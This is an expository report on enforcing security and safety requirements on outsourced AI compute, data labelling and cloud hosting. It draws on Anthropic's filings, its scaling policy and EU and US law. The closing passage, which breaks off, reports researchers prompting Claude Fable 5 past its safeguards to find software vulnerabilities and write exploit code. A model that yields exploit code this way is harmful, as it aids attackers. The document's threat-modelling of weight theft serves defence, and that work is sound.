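# Enforcing safety and security requirements on outsourced AI compute, data labelling and hosting

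## What developers outsource, and what control over it means

AI developers, the companies that train AI models and set the rules for how those models behave, outsource much of their work. They rent chips and data centres, pay outside firms to prepare training material, and sell access to finished models through the large cloud companies. A developer has no direct authority over these firms' employees or buildings. It relies on contracts, some technical means of checking the machines, and whatever pressure it can apply as a large customer. How well these keep a model safe and its secrets secure depends on what the developer outsources and to whom.

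### Compute, labelling and hosting

Any outside company that supplies one of these services is a contractor. A provider of compute, or computing power, supplies the chips on which a developer trains or runs its models, and usually also the building and staff. A labelling firm employs people who write, rate or annotate data used to train or test models. A hosting platform runs the finished model and sells access to it.

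The compute provider holds more of a developer's models and data than any other supplier. A trained model consists of a long list of numbers, its weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Chips have to load the weights into memory to use them, so the weights sit on the provider's machines, along with the training data and the code that embodies the developer's methods. Machines that serve the public also carry users' questions and the model's answers. One site can hold all of this. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* that Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, was running Claude on a million of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips across three US states by October 2025. Most of the chips answered users, but Anthropic used some of them for training in the evenings and paused that training during the day. An intruder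 in that cluster might therefore find customer conversations during the day and an unreleased model at night.

Labelling firms don't need the model's weights. They receive the raw material (conversations to rate, images to tag, problems to solve) and the instructions that tell workers what counts as a good answer. A rival who read those instructions would learn which skills the developer is trying to teach and how it grades them. An intrusion in 2026 at Mercor, which recruits specialists to write training data, drew attention to the risk of theft. The work can also harm the people who do it. The best-known example is Sama, whose workers in Kenya read violent and abusive text for OpenAI.

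The main thing at stake on a hosting platform is user traffic. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts. The cloud company bills them, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The platform therefore knows who the customer is, and the prompts and answers pass through its systems. If it also runs the model on its own machines, it holds the weights too. The developer may know much less about these customers than about those who sign up directly. Anthropic has warned investors that its customer checks vary by access channel, which could limit its ability to keep malicious users out, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

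The same few companies fill several of these roles, and some of them build rival models. Anthropic describes the cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". It told investors that these providers might "gain insight" into how its business runs and use it in their own competitive strategies (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). SpaceX, another supplier, disclosed that it was training its own model, Grok 5, at a site where it also rents capacity to Anthropic (quoted in Willison, 2026). A contractor can have a commercial reason to want what it holds, though this is not evidence that any of these companies has looked.

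### How much developers rent

The best public measure of the scale of outsourcing is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before first selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and amended it on 2 November. The Commission declared it effective on 18 November, the day Anthropic (2026) announced its share price. Investors can sue over false statements in the form, so its figures are more reliable than those in a press release. The figures cover only Anthropic. OpenAI, its closest rival, has so far filed confidentially.

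Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. It spent $7.3 billion in all of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal figure quoted in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The third quarter of 2026 alone cost about $10 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Less than a third of the first-half spending went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated that at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, so most of the rented capacity was used for the work that reveals most about future models.

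Anthropic has promised far larger sums for later years. Its purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, "substantially all" of it for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). About $70 billion of that falls due within twelve months (Boston 25 News, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*), and the last payments run to 2045. The total excludes another $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under deals with no fixed dollar amount (National Law Review, *Anthropic's S-1*). Labelling accounts for very little of these sums, so spending is a poor guide to how sensitive a contractor's work is.

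Eight suppliers appear by name. The amounts and dates below come from Tom's Hardware's list based on the October filing, except for the Google amount, which is the amended figure in Rijo's report.

| Supplier | What Anthropic gets | Stated amount | Runs until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Leased equipment built on Google's AI chips (TPUs) | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five years per lease |
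| Google | Cloud capacity on TPUs | About $121.3 billion | 2033 |
| SpaceXAI | Capacity on Nvidia chips | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 |
| Amazon | Cloud capacity, including Trainium chips | At least $110 billion | 2036 |
| Microsoft | Cloud capacity on Nvidia chips | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 |
| Nscale | Capacity on Nvidia chips | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 |
| Lambda | Capacity on Nvidia chips | About $41.3 billion | 2034 |
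| AMD | AMD's own AI chips | Expected to exceed $20 billion | First delivery in 2027 |

More than eight companies are involved. Anthropic mentions other deals without describing them, and each named supplier relies on landlords, builders, guards and maintenance crews whom Anthropic did not hire.

### Safety requirements and security requirements

Developers ask their contractors to meet safety and security requirements, which they could write into a contract. Safety requirements are meant to prevent harm to people, such as a filter against misuse or a protection for workers. Security requirements are meant to prevent theft, tampering or unauthorised access.

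| | Safety requirement | Security requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Stop a training run at once, at any hour, when the developer orders it | Let only vetted staff administer the machines that hold the weights |
| Labelling | Limit the hours a worker spends on violent material, and pay for counselling | Show the data only on computers from which workers cannot copy it |
| Hosting | Keep the developer's misuse filters switched on for every customer | Keep one customer's prompts out of reach of other customers and of staff who do not need them |

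Safety and security overlap in practice. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without any misuse filter, so a security failure becomes a safety failure. Accidents matter as well as attacks. Anthropic's list of risks includes someone inadvertently disabling a safeguard.

Many of these rules concern insiders, people whose jobs give them access to the systems. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic worries that an applicant might use a false identity to get a job there and reach its secrets, and that outsiders might pressure an employee to share them. Anthropic can screen the people it hires, but when another company staffs a data centre, that company does the screening, and Anthropic has to trust it or find some way to check.

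### Owning and operating

The owner of an asset holds legal title to it. The operator runs it day to day and directs the staff who handle it. For example, an investment company may own a hotel building while a hotel chain runs it under a management agreement. The chain hires the cleaners and issues the keys, and the investment company could not tell a cleaner which room to enter. A guest who leaves a laptop in a room has paid for the room but is neither its owner nor its operator, and cares about who has a key.

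In the simplest compute deal, one company both owns and operates the hardware. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own the data centres and chips that Claude runs on (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), and their own staff run them. Newer deals divide these roles among several companies. Under the Anthropic Direct programme, Anthropic obtains chips from suppliers such as Broadcom and has them installed in rented data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. Forlini adds that outside partners find the land and power and manage the sites. Forkast describes a company set up to buy Google TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. A financing company may therefore own a chip that only Anthropic uses, in a building that a data-centre firm operates.

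Anthropic Direct gives reason to doubt that a developer could gain full control by buying everything it uses. Anthropic gains a say over which chips it uses and where they go, but other companies' staff still look after the buildings, and owning the chips would not change who can get near them.

### Deciding, seeing and compelling

Control over outsourced work means being able to decide what the contractor does, see what it does, and compel it to change. A developer often has one of these abilities without the others.

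Anthropic decides from moment to moment what its rented machines compute, using software it built to assign its workloads to different chips at different cloud companies. That software doesn't show who has entered the building or logged in to the provider's own management system. A developer also has less power to decide at rented sites than at its own. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, but it was still working out what to do about capacity that it leases in existing ones, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. The promise concerns electricity, but a rule about locks or guards would meet the same difficulty, because someone else has to agree to it at a rented site.

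A developer can also see what a contractor is doing without being able to change it. Suppose a labelling firm gives the developer a live record of working hours, and the record shows people spending twice the agreed time on violent material. If the contract provides no penalty and no right to leave, the developer can do little except complain. Contractors can be in the same position towards developers. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that the cloud companies can see Anthropic's pricing and commercial terms. That access doesn't give them the right to set either.

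Perhaps the most common gap is that a developer can enforce its requirements on a provider but cannot see whether the provider is meeting them. Anthropic can leave its Google contract early only if Google commits a serious breach and fails to put it right. To use this power, Anthropic would first have to find out about the breach and be able to prove it. A developer that cannot inspect a provider's access records may never learn that the wrong person had access.

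A developer's power to compel a supplier can be too expensive to use, even if it works on paper. Kahn points out that Anthropic owes much of what it has promised its suppliers whether or not it uses the capacity, so walking out without good legal grounds would mean paying for idle machines. Replacement capacity is also expensive. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice in the third quarter of 2026 and told investors that it cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year deals. The supplier has reason to be careful too, since few customers could replace one that spends on this scale, but a developer short of chips is in a weak position to threaten to leave.

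A developer's control may also be crude. In ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software firm Avantra, says that when the US government ordered Anthropic in the summer of 2026 to block foreign nationals from its top models, the only way to comply in time was to switch the models off for everyone. Karstens was speaking as an outsider. If the account is right, Anthropic could stop the service but could not sort its users quickly enough to stop it for only some of them.

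### Contract terms

Developers compel suppliers mostly through law, and a few legal terms recur. A labelling job can illustrate them. Suppose a developer pays a firm to have workers rate violent text, each for no more than four hours a day.

Their agreement is a **contract**, a set of promises that a court will enforce. It generally binds only the parties that signed it. The firm owes it to the developer to keep the four-hour limit, but the workers, who signed a different agreement, may have no claim under this contract.

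If the firm keeps people at the task for eight hours, it commits a **breach**, meaning it fails to do what the contract requires. Contracts usually distinguish minor breaches from material ones, which are serious enough to let the other side end the contract. They often allow time to fix the problem first, and a breach that isn't fixed in that time is called "uncured".

A **remedy** is what the injured party can obtain after a breach: money, a court order, or an end to the contract. Money is the usual remedy, but it works better for late deliveries than for stolen model weights, because the thief still has a copy after the developer is compensated.

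The firm may pass half the work to a second company, its **subcontractor**. The developer has no contract with the subcontractor and generally cannot sue it for ignoring the limit. The developer depends on the firm to include the same limit in its contract with the subcontractor and to enforce it.

**Jurisdiction** is the power of a particular state's courts and officials to decide a case or give an order. Even if the developer and the firm agree to settle their disputes in a California court, the country where the raters work keeps its authority, and its labour inspectors and police answer to its own laws.

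## Mapping who owns, who operates and who can reach the assets

A contract generally binds only the companies that sign it, so a developer cannot write useful terms until it knows which landlords, lenders and guard firms its supplier depends on. The developer can find out by mapping who owns, operates and can reach each part of the site.

### Drawing up the map

Each map should cover a single site, because a supplier may own one building and rent another. Its rows list the layers a running model depends on, from the land to the people.

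| Layer | What it includes | What someone with access could do |
|---|---|---|
| Land and building | Plot, halls, doors, cameras | Enter, or let someone else in |
| Power | Grid connection, substation, backup supply | Cut off a running model |
| Chips | Processors and the servers that hold them | Remove parts or attach a device |
| Network | Switches, cables, links to the outside | Copy or redirect traffic |
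| Host software | Operating system and the tools that start, stop and update machines | Change what a machine runs, or read its memory |
| Encryption keys | Secret codes that unlock scrambled data | Read files that would otherwise be useless |
| Weights | Stored files, and the working copy in memory | Copy the model |
| Staff | Everyone who works on the other layers | Misuse their own access, or lend it to others |

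Leases, loan documents and securities filings usually identify the owner. They may also show who could step in after a default, and the developer should record those companies too, because a guarantor may later have a say over who enters the building. The operator may not be the company that signed the contract, so the developer can ask which company's managers direct the technicians.

Mapping access takes the most work. The developer needs to list the people who can walk up to a machine, those who can log in to it remotely, and those who can approve either kind of access for somebody else. An executive who has never entered a data hall may still be able to authorise a visit. Each entry should also give its evidence, whether that is a document, an inspection or only the supplier's word. The developer should write "unknown" instead of guessing, so that it knows what to ask about before signing.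 It needs to update the map whenever a supplier hires a subcontractor, sells a building or misses a loan payment.

Keys and weights have separate rows because encryption protects some copies of a model better than others. If the developer encrypts the files on a disk and keeps the key, a thief who takes the disk can't read them. But a chip has to decrypt the weights to compute with them, so on an ordinary machine someone with enough control over the hardware or host software may be able to read them while the model runs. Some newer chips also keep data encrypted in memory and can prove their configuration through remote attestation, a signed report of what they are running.

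The four maps below cover set-ups that developers use. "Not public" means that the published descriptions of a deal leave the point out.

### A site that a specialist builds for the developer

Anthropic ordered data centres to its own specification from Fluidstack, a company that supplies AI computing capacity. Anthropic (2025) announced the $50 billion project in November 2025 and expected it to create about 800 permanent jobs and 2,400 construction jobs, but did not say who would own or run the sites.

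The research group Epoch AI, in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), traced the ownership of five sites with a combined capacity of about 1.4 gigawatts. At each site, a separate project company borrows money, builds and owns the data centre, and leases it to Fluidstack, which supplies the capacity to Anthropic. TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8 each sponsor one site. Fluidstack is a partner in the joint ventures behind the other two, so it is a part-owner of those two sites and only a tenant at the other three.

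Lake Mariner, in upstate New York, is the best documented site. According to TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025), a TeraWulf subsidiary leases the buildings there to Fluidstack for ten years, along with their equipment and fixtures. TeraWulf rents the land from a company controlled by a member of its own management, and the buildings will pass to that company when the ground lease ends. TeraWulf also provides power, physical security and maintenance under its leases to Fluidstack, so if Anthropic wanted different guards, it would have to ask Fluidstack to ask TeraWulf. The landlord might also have a say, because a May 2025 version of the ground lease required its consent to replace TeraWulf as operator unless TeraWulf was in serious default. The landlord could not withhold consent unreasonably.

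If Fluidstack stops paying rent or becomes insolvent, Google can also take over as tenant by settling the arrears, or it can pay a termination fee instead. In return for this backing, TeraWulf gave Google the right to buy its shares at a cent each. Google builds models that compete with those of Anthropic, whose machines are in the building. Taking over the lease wouldn't give Google the passwords, and Google would have a commercial reason to keep a paying customer, but a tenant normally has some control over who enters. TeraWulf also disclosed agreements with unnamed "certain providers" covering property that will be used on the site, and in some circumstances they too could take over the lease.

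Anthropic has more influence over the design of its sites than over their staff. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*, it helps design data centres that other companies build and operate, and it buys chips and cooling equipment for them. Fluidstack objected to some of its designs because power fluctuations might damage equipment, and the two companies had to find a solution. At TeraWulf's New York site, electricians were so scarce that Anthropic and TeraWulf asked the local union for the names of travelling workers. People who wire a building have a chance to tamper with it before any model weights arrive, and a map of who has access made at the planning stage would have missed these electricians.

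| Layer at Lake Mariner | Owner | Operator | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and building | Landlord (land); TeraWulf project company (buildings) | TeraWulf | TeraWulf's guards and crews, Fluidstack, and visitors they admit |
| Power | Not public in full | TeraWulf | TeraWulf's crews; others not public |
| Chips | Depends on the chip deal | Probably Fluidstack | Site technicians; full list not public |
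| Network | Not public | Probably Fluidstack | Not public |
| Host software | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Encryption keys | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Weights | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's authorised staff; others not public |
| Staff | TeraWulf, Fluidstack and their subcontractors employ them | Each employer | Each employer's managers |

A site's operator may change while its owner stays the same. In June 2026 Reuters' *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google* relayed a report that Anthropic planned to lease and manage data centres itself and had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements. The prospectus described a smaller role for Anthropic, with partners still running the sites under Anthropic Direct, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026). If Anthropic took over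 management of a site, it would gain authority over the guards and technicians without buying the site.

### Chips that a financing company owns

Many of the chips in these buildings belong to yet another party. Epoch AI describes a company called AI XPV Platform, which exists for a single transaction. Investors led by Apollo-managed funds committed to lend it $34.5 billion. It uses the money to buy racks of Google TPUs that will draw more than a gigawatt of power, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders, who can claim the racks if Anthropic stops paying.

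Broadcom, which helps Google design the TPUs, backs $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. A second deal, announced in October 2026, will raise $63 billion to buy more chips for Anthropic to rent, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026).

CNA's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* reports that Broadcom supplies hardware, takes part in the leasing and has agreed to lend Anthropic money. Anthropic told investors that these roles create "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect its access to computing power. Some defaults could also make much of the rent due at once. The people who can reach the racks may then change quickly, when Anthropic is least able to negotiate. Anthropic would want to erase its disks before anyone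 removed a rack. Whether it has the right and the time to do so is not public.

| Layer under the TPU lease | Owner | Operator | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land, building and power | The site's owners | The site's operator | As at the site that houses the racks |
| Chips | AI XPV Platform | Not public; probably the site's operator | Site technicians; Broadcom or a buyer after a default |
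| Network and host software | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Encryption keys | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Weights | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's authorised staff; others not public |
| Staff | The site's companies employ them | The site's companies | The site's managers |

### Bare-metal and managed services

With a bare-metal service, the developer rents whole machines and installs its own software on them. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, sells this kind of service. Contracts vary, but the developer usually chooses the operating system, creates the user accounts and can encrypt the disks with its own keys. The provider keeps control of the building, the switches and the servers' management controllers, which are small computers on the circuit boards that can restart a machine or reinstall its software even when the main system is off. If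 the developer held the encryption key, a technician who replaces a failed disk can't read the data on it. The technician could still interfere with a running machine, and the developer would depend on cameras, escorts and tamper checks to detect it.

| Layer in a typical bare-metal service | Owner | Operator | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land, building and power | Provider or its landlord | Provider or its landlord | Guards, electricians and maintenance crews |
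| Chips | Provider or its lenders' vehicle | Provider | Provider's technicians, physically; developer, remotely |
| Network | Provider | Provider; developer may configure its own part | Provider's network engineers |
| Host software | Developer, or the suppliers who license it | Developer; provider runs the management controllers | Developer's administrators; some provider staff through the controllers |
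| Encryption keys | Developer, if it sets them up itself | Developer | Developer's key managers |
| Weights | Developer | Developer | Developer's staff; a skilled person with control of the hardware |
| Staff | Provider employs those on site | Provider | Provider's managers |

A managed service from a large cloud company involves far fewer businesses. The developer delivers a copy of its model, and the cloud company runs the machines and the software that answers customers. One company can set a single standard for guards, administrators and logs, and it may have better security than a young specialist. In return, the developer gives up much more control. It cannot inspect the operating system or choose who administers it, and the cloud company often stores the encryption keys in its own key-management service. The developer may be able to set rules on who can use a key, but it relies on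 the cloud company's software to apply them. Anthropic has not published who holds the keys to Claude on each platform.

| Layer in a typical managed service | Owner | Operator | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land, building and power | Cloud company or its landlord | Cloud company or its landlord | Guards and maintenance crews |
| Chips and network | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company's technicians and engineers |
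| Host software | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company's administrators, within its own limits |
| Encryption keys | Varies; not public for Claude | Usually the cloud company's key service | Varies; not public for Claude |
| Weights | Developer | Cloud company | Staff and systems that the cloud company authorises |
| Staff | Cloud company employs them | Cloud company | Cloud company's managers |

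Owning the chips therefore does little for security. AI XPV Platform will own tens of billions of dollars' worth of racks, yet it has no evident role in running them. A developer that held the disk keys and administrator accounts, and could approve or remove on-site staff, would have far more control than one that only owned the hardware. Ownership matters mainly when a deal fails, because the owner can then sell or remove the machines.

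### Whether a cloud company's staff count as insiders

After a developer lists who can reach its weights, it has to decide which of those people to defend against. Anthropic's position on this was disputed in 2025.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary document that sets out the company's rules on catastrophic risk. It required protections called ASL-3 for models with certain dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic promised that these would leave it "highly protected" against most attempts to steal model weights. The promise covered attackers such as criminal hackers, corporate espionage teams and employees. It excluded states that targeted Anthropic specifically, about ten other groups with comparable resources, and some insiders.

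On 14 May 2025 Anthropic widened the exception for insiders, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a minor revision to a footnote. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. An insider counted as sophisticated if they had standing access to systems that process weights, or could request temporary access. Anthropic did not specify whether an insider had to work for Anthropic.

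Oliver Habryka, who runs the AI safety non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued later that year that Anthropic was probably breaking this policy. Anthropic had promised to resist corporate espionage teams and had made no exception for those at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Claude ran in many of these companies' ordinary data centres. Habryka argued that an espionage team at one of them, with a senior executive's backing, could alter the access logs or send a new copy of the model to a different machine, then take as long as it needed to read the weights from the hardware's memory. Anthropic had published a paper on what it would take to prevent this, but Habryka believed that most data centres did not yet meet that standard.

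Habryka thought a theft was unlikely, estimating about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider the attempt worth the risk within a year. Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, thought even this was far too high, since a theft would be a crime and Microsoft would lose far more than it could gain. Habryka replied that Volkswagen's managers had cheated on emissions tests when they had less to gain. Habryka cared less about the likelihood of a theft than about whether Anthropic's written commitments meant anything.

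Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections without exception in every environment where it deployed its models, including the clouds. Clinton could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka then asked whether this meant that a cloud company could not extract the weights even with senior executives' support. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied briefly that the 14 May change dealt with the concern. This was a different defence from Clinton's first, because it relied on the protections not having to stop a certain class of attacker.

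Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed at first that the change had put Habryka's scenario out of scope. Karnofsky thought it natural to count people with authorised access at a partner company as insiders, and cited the US cybersecurity agency's definition of insider threats. At the models' current level of ability, Karnofsky was more worried about terrorists who might steal a model opportunistically than about a cloud company.

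Habryka and Karnofsky then tried to estimate how many people the exception covered, though neither had a list of them. Habryka guessed 2,000 to 3,000 if it covered everyone who could get at the machines, whereas readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to weights, and expected Anthropic's own staff to outnumber the outsiders. They were counting different people, because Karnofsky was thinking of those with permission to use the weights, while the policy referred to access to the systems that process them. Habryka later guessed that hundreds of people still had both the opportunity and a motive, or perhaps only tens, depending on whom Anthropic had authorised.

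Under Karnofsky's clarification, only people with permission to use the weights counted as sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic had promised to resist a cloud technician without that permission. Karnofsky accepted this and believed that Anthropic was well protected against such people, but added that others were responsible for that judgement and knew the details better. Another participant noted that Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee can log in to a customer's machine, and that the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps. Habryka replied that a team with unlimited time and physical access would not need to log in.

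Habryka had the better reading of the text. Anthropic had listed "internal employees" among the attackers and had separately required itself to document how models would stay protected in a partner's environment. It would be odd to do both if a partner's staff already counted as insiders. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic broke its promise, because that depends on protections it has not described in public. Karnofsky said the next version should clarify the point or change the rule.

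Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten in February, drops the list of attackers that ASL-3 had to stop and promises to maintain or improve Anthropic's ASL-3 protections. It does not define "insider" or mention cloud companies' staff. For the most capable models, it recommends that developers guard against "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" and restrict what "employees and contractors" can do, including the chief executive. The word "contractors" might cover a cloud company's technicians, or only people whom Anthropic hires individually. Anthropic offers this as advice to the whole industry and does not commit to following it if other companies do not. The policy also suggests that companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights, which could one day mean that Anthropic no longer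 counts Google and Microsoft as potential attackers.

Two other provisions bear on cloud companies. A designated officer reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. Anthropic must also publish regular reports on its risks and protections, but it may black out details to meet its contracts with third parties, so the arrangements at a particular cloud company could stay hidden. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by 26 May 2026 and mentioned neither insiders nor partners' staff in its summaries of the changes. A developer could avoid the ambiguity by stating, for everyone on its map who can reach the weights, whether it commits to defending against them.

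## What governments require, permit and override

Developers and their contractors work under the laws of at least two countries, the developer's own and the one where the machines or workers are. Some of these laws require particular terms in their contracts. Others let a government shut down a service, demand data or decide who may use a chip, regardless of the contract.

### Laws that shape the contract

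Four laws and one voluntary code have the most effect on the contracts that AI developers sign. Three of the laws are from the EU. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers privacy, the AI Act covers artificial intelligence, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) governs how financial firms buy technology. The fourth law, California's SB 53, covers the developers of the largest models. The voluntary code is the EU's code of practice for companies that make general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task.

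| Law or code | Whom it binds | Who can punish | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 28 | Companies that use personal data, and those that handle it for them | National privacy regulators; people who suffer harm can also sue | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, Article 25(4) | Companies that sell high-risk AI systems, and their suppliers | National regulators | Depends on national law |
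| EU code of practice, security chapter | Developers of the most capable models, if they sign | European Commission, under the AI Act itself | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with the heaviest duties on those earning over $500 million a year | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| DORA, Articles 28 to 30 | Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU | Financial supervisors | Depends on national law; separate daily penalties for critical suppliers |

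Article 28 of the GDPR applies to personal data, which includes most conversations with a chatbot. The company that decides why and how to use the data is the controller, and a company that handles it on the controller's behalf is a processor. When members of the public chat with Claude, Anthropic is normally the controller and the cloud company that stores the chats is its processor. If a hospital builds a service on Claude, the hospital is normally the controller, Anthropic its processor and the cloud company a sub-processor.

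The controller and processor must sign a contract that requires the processor to follow the controller's documented instructions, keep the data secure and confidential, delete or return it when the service ends, and allow audits, including inspections. The processor needs the controller's written authorisation to hire a sub-processor, and must impose the same data protection duties on that company. If the sub-processor fails to meet them, the processor remains fully liable to the controller.

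Article 28 is much less useful for protecting model weights, because a developer can use it to inspect the machines that hold a model only if those machines also hold personal data. European regulators have accepted that some models may themselves contain personal data, so a developer could argue that Article 28 covers the weights, but it can't rely on that argument succeeding.

Article 25(4) of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit. The provider, which is the company that puts the system on the market, must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a component or service for it. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. This rule will often apply to developers as suppliers. If a recruitment firm builds a screening tool on Claude, it will need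 an agreement with Anthropic and may need one with the cloud company that runs the tool.

The duty does not apply yet. The EU adopted amendments in June 2026 that moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside other products, according to Leaseurope (2026), the leasing industry's European federation. PPC Land connects the new dates to Chapter III of the Act, which contains Article 25. Once the duty applies, enforcement against suppliers may still be weak. The Act sets EU-wide maximum fines for breaches of certain articles, but the version adopted in 2024 does not include Article 25 among them. A provider could therefore face a large fine for failing its own duties, while the supplier that withheld the information would face whatever penalty its national law provides.

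Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect both the model and its "physical infrastructure", which often belongs to a compute provider that Article 55 does not bind. Developers can sign the code of practice to help show that they comply. Its security chapter asks them to specify which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. It also asks them to keep track of copies of unreleased weights, restrict physical access to the machines that hold them, and check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could access the weights.

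The code prescribes no contract wording, but a developer that trains in another company's data centre can do much of this only through its contract with that company. It is unclear whether "contractors" in the code covers a cloud company's technicians, and Anthropic's own policy is unclear on the same point. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

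SB 53, in force since January 2026, also leaves the wording of contracts to the parties. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. If a developer's framework promises to protect its weights wherever they are held, California's attorney general can act against the developer over a failure at a rented site, but can't use the same provision against the compute provider. Developers must report unauthorised access to weights only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer would not have to report the theft of a model from a provider's machines if the thief had not yet used it.

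DORA sets the most demanding contract terms of the five, but they are for the benefit of banks. Article 28 leaves a bank fully responsible for its legal duties when it outsources, and requires it to keep a register of its technology contracts. Article 29 requires it to consider, before signing, whether it would depend too heavily on one supplier and whether a long chain of subcontractors would make supervision difficult. Under Article 30, every contract must name the countries where the supplier will process data and require the supplier to help during incidents. If the service supports a critical function, the bank must also have unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and enough time to move the service elsewhere when the contract ends.

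A developer that sells a model to an EU bank will have to accept terms like these, and may then need matching promises from its own compute provider. It can also use DORA in bargaining, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft already give banks audit rights under special terms for financial customers. An audit right may not reveal much in practice, however. European supervisors named all three companies' cloud businesses as critical suppliers in November 2025, which allows the supervisors to inspect them directly.

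### Why a contract cannot change a party's legal status

Companies can agree who will do a task, who will pay if it goes wrong and who must report a problem. But regulators decide whether a company is a controller or a processor by what it does, whatever the companies have agreed.

SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, regarded itself as a processor working for the banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury served subpoenas on SWIFT's American operating centre, and SWIFT handed over data and itself negotiated safeguards with the Treasury. In 2006, a committee of EU privacy regulators concluded that SWIFT had taken decisions that belong to a controller and that it shared responsibility with the banks. The GDPR now contains the same principle, so a labelling firm that used a developer's data to train its own model would become the controller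 for that use, even if the contract called it a processor.

A contract clause does not by itself make a company subject to every duty in the EU AI Act, but a company can become a provider by rebranding a system or substantially modifying it (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026, *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*). In cases of rebranding, Article 25 lets the parties divide the duties differently by contract. Employment law can also limit the effect of contracts. Kenyan judges have let content moderators sue Meta even though a contractor hired them.

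A developer can still ask for an indemnity, a promise that the contractor will repay losses it causes. If a regulator fines the developer because a labelling firm leaked data, the developer pays the fine and then tries to recover the money from the firm. Some countries may not let a company pass on a regulatory fine. Even where they do, an indemnity from a small labelling firm is worth no more than the firm can pay.

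### How a letter switched off Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop supplying models it had already sold to customers worldwide. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

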